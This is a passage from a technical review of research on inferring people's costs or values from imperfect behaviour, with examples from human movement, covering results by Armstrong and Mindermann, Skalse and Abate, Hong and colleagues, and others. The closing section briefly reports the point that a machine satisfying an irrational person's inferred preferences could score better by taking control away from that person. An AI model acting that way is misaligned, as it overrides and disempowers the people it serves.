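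Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and cost function that fits the behaviour does not identify a sensible one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. First, applying the planner to the cost function yields the behaviour and takes only a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Second, a few extra lines also turn the behaviour into a useless pair, so such pairs are about as simple as possible. Third, a sensible pair has to specify how much of each action is due to preference and how much to error, and this extra information probably makes its program longer.

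The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The first two steps assume a programming language in which the extra operations are short. But the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the cost and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish someone who avoids effort competently from someone who seeks effort and always gets it wrong.

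Armstrong and Mindermann assume discrete states and a finite set of actions, but neither the planner that ignores costs nor the reversal of signs depends on these assumptions, so both also apply to arm movements.

The choice between these pairs matters to an engineer who wants to use the cost function with a better planner than the person's. A robot that optimizes the fourth pair's cost function well would do the opposite of one that optimizes the first pair's.

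### Evidence about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the cost, which they can't deduce from behaviour alone. For movement, some of these assumptions are easy to defend. An experimenter can determine part of the planner by measuring a person's motor noise separately, and part of the cost by asking or paying people to touch a dot. Reaction times might also help, because someone who compares both sides of the cup before every reach would probably start more slowly when the two are nearly equal in cost, while someone who repeats the last reach would not.

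Formally, all of this is more behaviour that a sufficiently strange planner could explain. A person who touches the dot might be trying to miss it and failing every time. We reject that explanation because we already make a fairly safe assumption about the planner, which is that people usually try to follow simple instructions and are reasonably good at it.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated whether an algorithm could learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a reversed planner with reversed costs fits every task equally well. So they tried adding a second assumption, either that the analyst knows the person's costs in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

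When the costs of some tasks are known, the algorithm first trains a neural network planner to turn those costs into the person's behaviour. It then keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the unknown costs of the other tasks until the planner reproduces the person's behaviour in them. When no costs are known, it learns the planner and the costs together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

Shah and colleagues tested learning the demonstrator's planner on simulated people navigating a grid. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions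 did better, even when the learner knew some of the costs. Shah and colleagues expected their approach to improve as planning networks did.

A similar experiment on movement could use tasks with known payments to learn how a person responds to differences in cost, then apply the learned model of their planning to tasks without payments. This would work only if the person planned the same way in both. Shah and colleagues warn that people's biases probably differ between kinds of task, and the contrast between treadmill walkers and people with vibrating wrists gives some support to this.

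### Errors that leave the cost usable

A model of the demonstrator doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless for three common models, assuming finite states and actions and unlimited data. In their setup, the analyst assumes a model f, which maps each cost function to a policy, but the demonstrator follows a different model g. If the true cost is C*, the analyst sees the policy g(C*) and infers some cost C′ for which f(C′) = g(C*).

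The weaker of their two standards of success requires C′ and C* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The Boltzmann model in the table makes an action's probability proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the lowest long-run cost achievable after that action. The maximum causal entropy model balances cost against randomness in the person's choices.

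| Analyst's model | Optimal policies are right | Full ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

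The Boltzmann row applies to movement if we treat each valley as a single option. In the earlier example, the true difference in cost is 2, and the model predicts that 88% of movements will use the lower-cost valley. If only 60% do, the analyst infers a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which is much too small but still has the correct sign. The trapped people, whose movements gave an estimate of −1.39, fail the condition in the table because they don't take the best option most often.

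Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these all-or-nothing standards with a distance between cost functions. They first remove everything from each cost function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, including its overall scale, which leaves two vectors of length 1. The distance is half the length of their difference. It is 0 if the cost functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

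By their definition, f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(C₁) = g(C₂), the distance between C₁ and C₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(C₁) = f(C₂), the distance between C₁ and C₂ is at most ε.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can.
4. f and g are different models.

The first condition matters most because it limits the error in the inferred cost. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, they proved that f is ε-robust to g exactly when a person who follows g always behaves as f would predict for some cost within ε of the true one. So a modelling error does little harm if it makes the person look like someone with slightly different preferences. In the valley example, the estimate of −1.39 is at distance 1 from the true difference, and the estimate of 0.41 is at distance 0 because this measure ignores scale.

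### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate also proved that some very small errors can have large effects, and their first such result concerns small changes in behaviour. Suppose that passing a pillar on the right costs 0.004 less than passing it on the left, so the maximum entropy model sends 50.1% of walkers to the right. If only 49.9% go right, the analyst infers the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from the truth. Skalse and Abate show that cases like this exist for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with cost, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Requiring all cost functions to have a certain size doesn't solve the problem, because a large cost function can consist almost entirely of terms that cancel out.

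The large distance is less worrying than it looks, because a walker who follows the inferred cost past the pillar loses only 0.004. The distance measures this loss relative to the largest possible loss, which here is also 0.004, so it comes out large.

Errors in the discount factor γ, which multiplies a cost for each step of delay, can also mislead. Skalse and Abate give an example that we can adapt to a person who may reach directly for a phone or pause on the way. Take any cost function, subtract 0.9x from the cost of moving to the pause and add x to the cost of moving on from it. For someone with γ = 0.9, the delayed x counts as 0.9x, so the two changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. For someone with γ = 0.91, the total cost of pausing rises by 0.01x, which is 10 if x is 1,000.

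Errors in the dynamics have similar effects. Suppose a person aims straight ahead, but noise makes the hand land straight ahead, to the left or to the right with equal probability. One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to each landing place. Another assigns 5 to landing straight ahead and −1 to landing on either side. The expected cost is 1 under both, so the person behaves identically. A robot with precise motors always lands straight ahead, which has a cost of 1 under the first function and 5 under the second. If staying still has a cost of 3, the robot should reach if it is minimizing the first function and stay still if it is minimizing the second.

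In both examples, two very different cost functions produce the same behaviour, so the analyst infers the same cost from both. If the two are a distance of 1 apart, the inferred cost must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics is. They describe costs 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle is 60 degrees, which is still a large error, and orthogonal costs are 0.71 apart. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they add that even a correct model can't guarantee good behaviour once the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

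These theorems allow any cost function over a finite set of moves, whereas movement studies usually allow only a weighted sum of a few features. A sum of squared torques and squared accelerations can't assign a cost of 5 to one landing place and −1 to the places beside it. Reaching models also often sum costs without discounting. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the cost functions could remove some of their counterexamples, but only if the true cost is in the restricted family. They also leave out partial observability, which matters for movement because people sense their own limbs imperfectly.

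The theorems show that any guarantee against being misled by a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator has to come partly from the features, and that analysts who use flexible neural networks as cost functions have less protection. They don't show that small errors in the model ruin the inferred costs of reaching.

### When a better model guarantees a better cost

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also starts with a negative result but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It measures the error in a model of the person by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from their real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of the person's actions and the probability the model gives them. It measures the error in the cost by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

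Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions. For any model and any set of recordings, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. They do this by adding narrow spikes of probability at the recorded actions. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and they multiply the demonstrator's probability density by up to a billion in a tiny window around one action. The window can be so narrow that the demonstrator almost never acts within it, which keeps the divergence from the model small. But if the only recorded action falls in the window, the analyst infers a parameter close to 1 when the truth is close to 0.

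Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. It would require the demonstrator to have a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, and a new set of recordings would almost certainly miss it.

Their positive result assumes that only one set of parameters θ* fits best and that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that, for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability curves downward as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least some constant c > 0 in every direction. If D is the model's average divergence at the true parameters, the inferred parameters θ′ satisfy

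E‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

With unlimited data, no parameters can fit the person's actions better than the real probabilities do, and the true parameters fit worse than those probabilities by the divergence D. The inferred parameters are the ones that fit best, but they can fit better than the true ones by at most D. If the true parameters are a distance d from the inferred ones, they fit worse by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 can't exceed D. The squared error d² is therefore at most 2D/c, and halving the bound on d requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

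The maximum entropy model with weighted features and deterministic dynamics has the general shape the bound requires, because its log-likelihood is concave in the weights. The constant c is the smallest variance, across the model's trajectories, of any weighted sum of features whose squared weights add up to 1. If two features are almost interchangeable, as joint velocity and joint jerk can be, c is close to zero and the bound is weak.

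In the valley example, suppose the true difference is 2 and the analyst considers differences between −2 and 2, so that c is about 0.105. If 13% of movements use the costlier valley instead of the predicted 12%, D is about 0.0005 and the bound allows an error of 0.10, which is also the actual error. If people are trapped and 80% use the costlier valley, D is 1.23 and the bound allows an error of 4.8, while the actual error is 3.39. The theorem holds in both cases, but it guarantees a small error only in the first.

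Skalse and Abate object that parameters can be close even when the costs rank policies in opposite orders, as they do for the pillar. They also object that several cost functions often fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it, in which moving up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between. Their bound for a person who misjudges the dynamics is very loose. In their grid experiments, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, it limits the divergence to 75,000 times the error in the dynamics.

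Their experiments were more encouraging than this bound. In one set, simulated players landed a spacecraft using continuous thrust, and the algorithm used 10,000 observations to infer which of 32 horizontal positions held the landing pad. The experimenters repeated this ten times for each condition. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others had not finished training. In both cases, smaller errors in the model were associated with smaller errors in the inferred position.

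Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with discrete controls. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The experimenters trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then tested models ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the imitation policy.

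The experimenters knew where the pad was, which is rare in studies of people. But the last model in the series was correct by construction, so improvement towards the end was expected. The more informative finding is that no small modelling error caused a large error in the inferred position. The task also had only one unknown, so it couldn't reveal the confusion between features that makes c small.

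### Learning more from imperfect people

Imperfect behaviour, if modelled correctly, can reveal more about a person's costs than perfect behaviour would. In the valley example, a perfect planner always uses the lower-cost valley, so after 100 movements the analyst knows which valley costs less but not by how much. A person who follows the maximum entropy model uses the higher-cost valley about 12 times in 100, which gives an estimated cost difference of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3.

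Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect for several kinds of bias. They started with the standard equation for optimal planning, which in terms of cost is

V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [cost + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, and P gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a. Changing one part of the equation gives the person a particular bias. Replacing the minimum with a softer choice makes them noisy, changing P makes them optimistic or overconfident, and lowering γ makes them short-sighted.

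Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and calculated exactly how much a recording revealed about which of 64 cost functions was correct. With recordings of 30 steps, every type of bias at its most informative setting revealed more than optimal behaviour did, except a distorted perception of gains and losses. A strong form of optimism was the most informative. Because the comparison used only the best setting of each bias, it doesn't show how much a typical biased person would reveal.

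In one driving example, the best plan for a far-sighted driver is the same whether or not they care about speed, so the way they merge doesn't reveal this preference. A short-sighted driver's behavior does reveal it, because one who cares about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't care stays in lane.

People stuck in a worse local optimum could be informative for a similar reason. If everyone used the best route, their movements would reveal nothing about a feature that varies only along other routes. Someone stuck on another route shows how they trade that feature against effort, provided the analyst models them as only locally optimal.

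Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the recordings and keeping the initial beliefs. But a model with the right type of bias and a slightly wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

### Machines that learn human values

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people value by watching them, and they considered movement only as an example, if at all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine can't do this without normative assumptions, however powerful it becomes. They also point out that a machine trying to satisfy an irrational person's inferred preferences could often score better by taking control away from that person. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse methods cautiously, checking the results and combining behaviour with other evidence. Hong and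 colleagues conclude that work on better models of people is worthwhile, and Chan and colleagues think analysts should probably stop assuming rationality.

Evidence from human movement contributes very little to these conclusions. The negative results are mathematical, and Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues used simulated people. The only new human data came from the ten people playing the landing game. The experiments on wrists, walking and reaching add examples of behaviour that violates the standard models, but they don't show how often choices about work, money or politics violate those models in the same way.

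Movement is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can independently measure some of its costs, such as energy. They cannot do this for most of what people value, so an analyst with the wrong model has fewer ways to discover the error.
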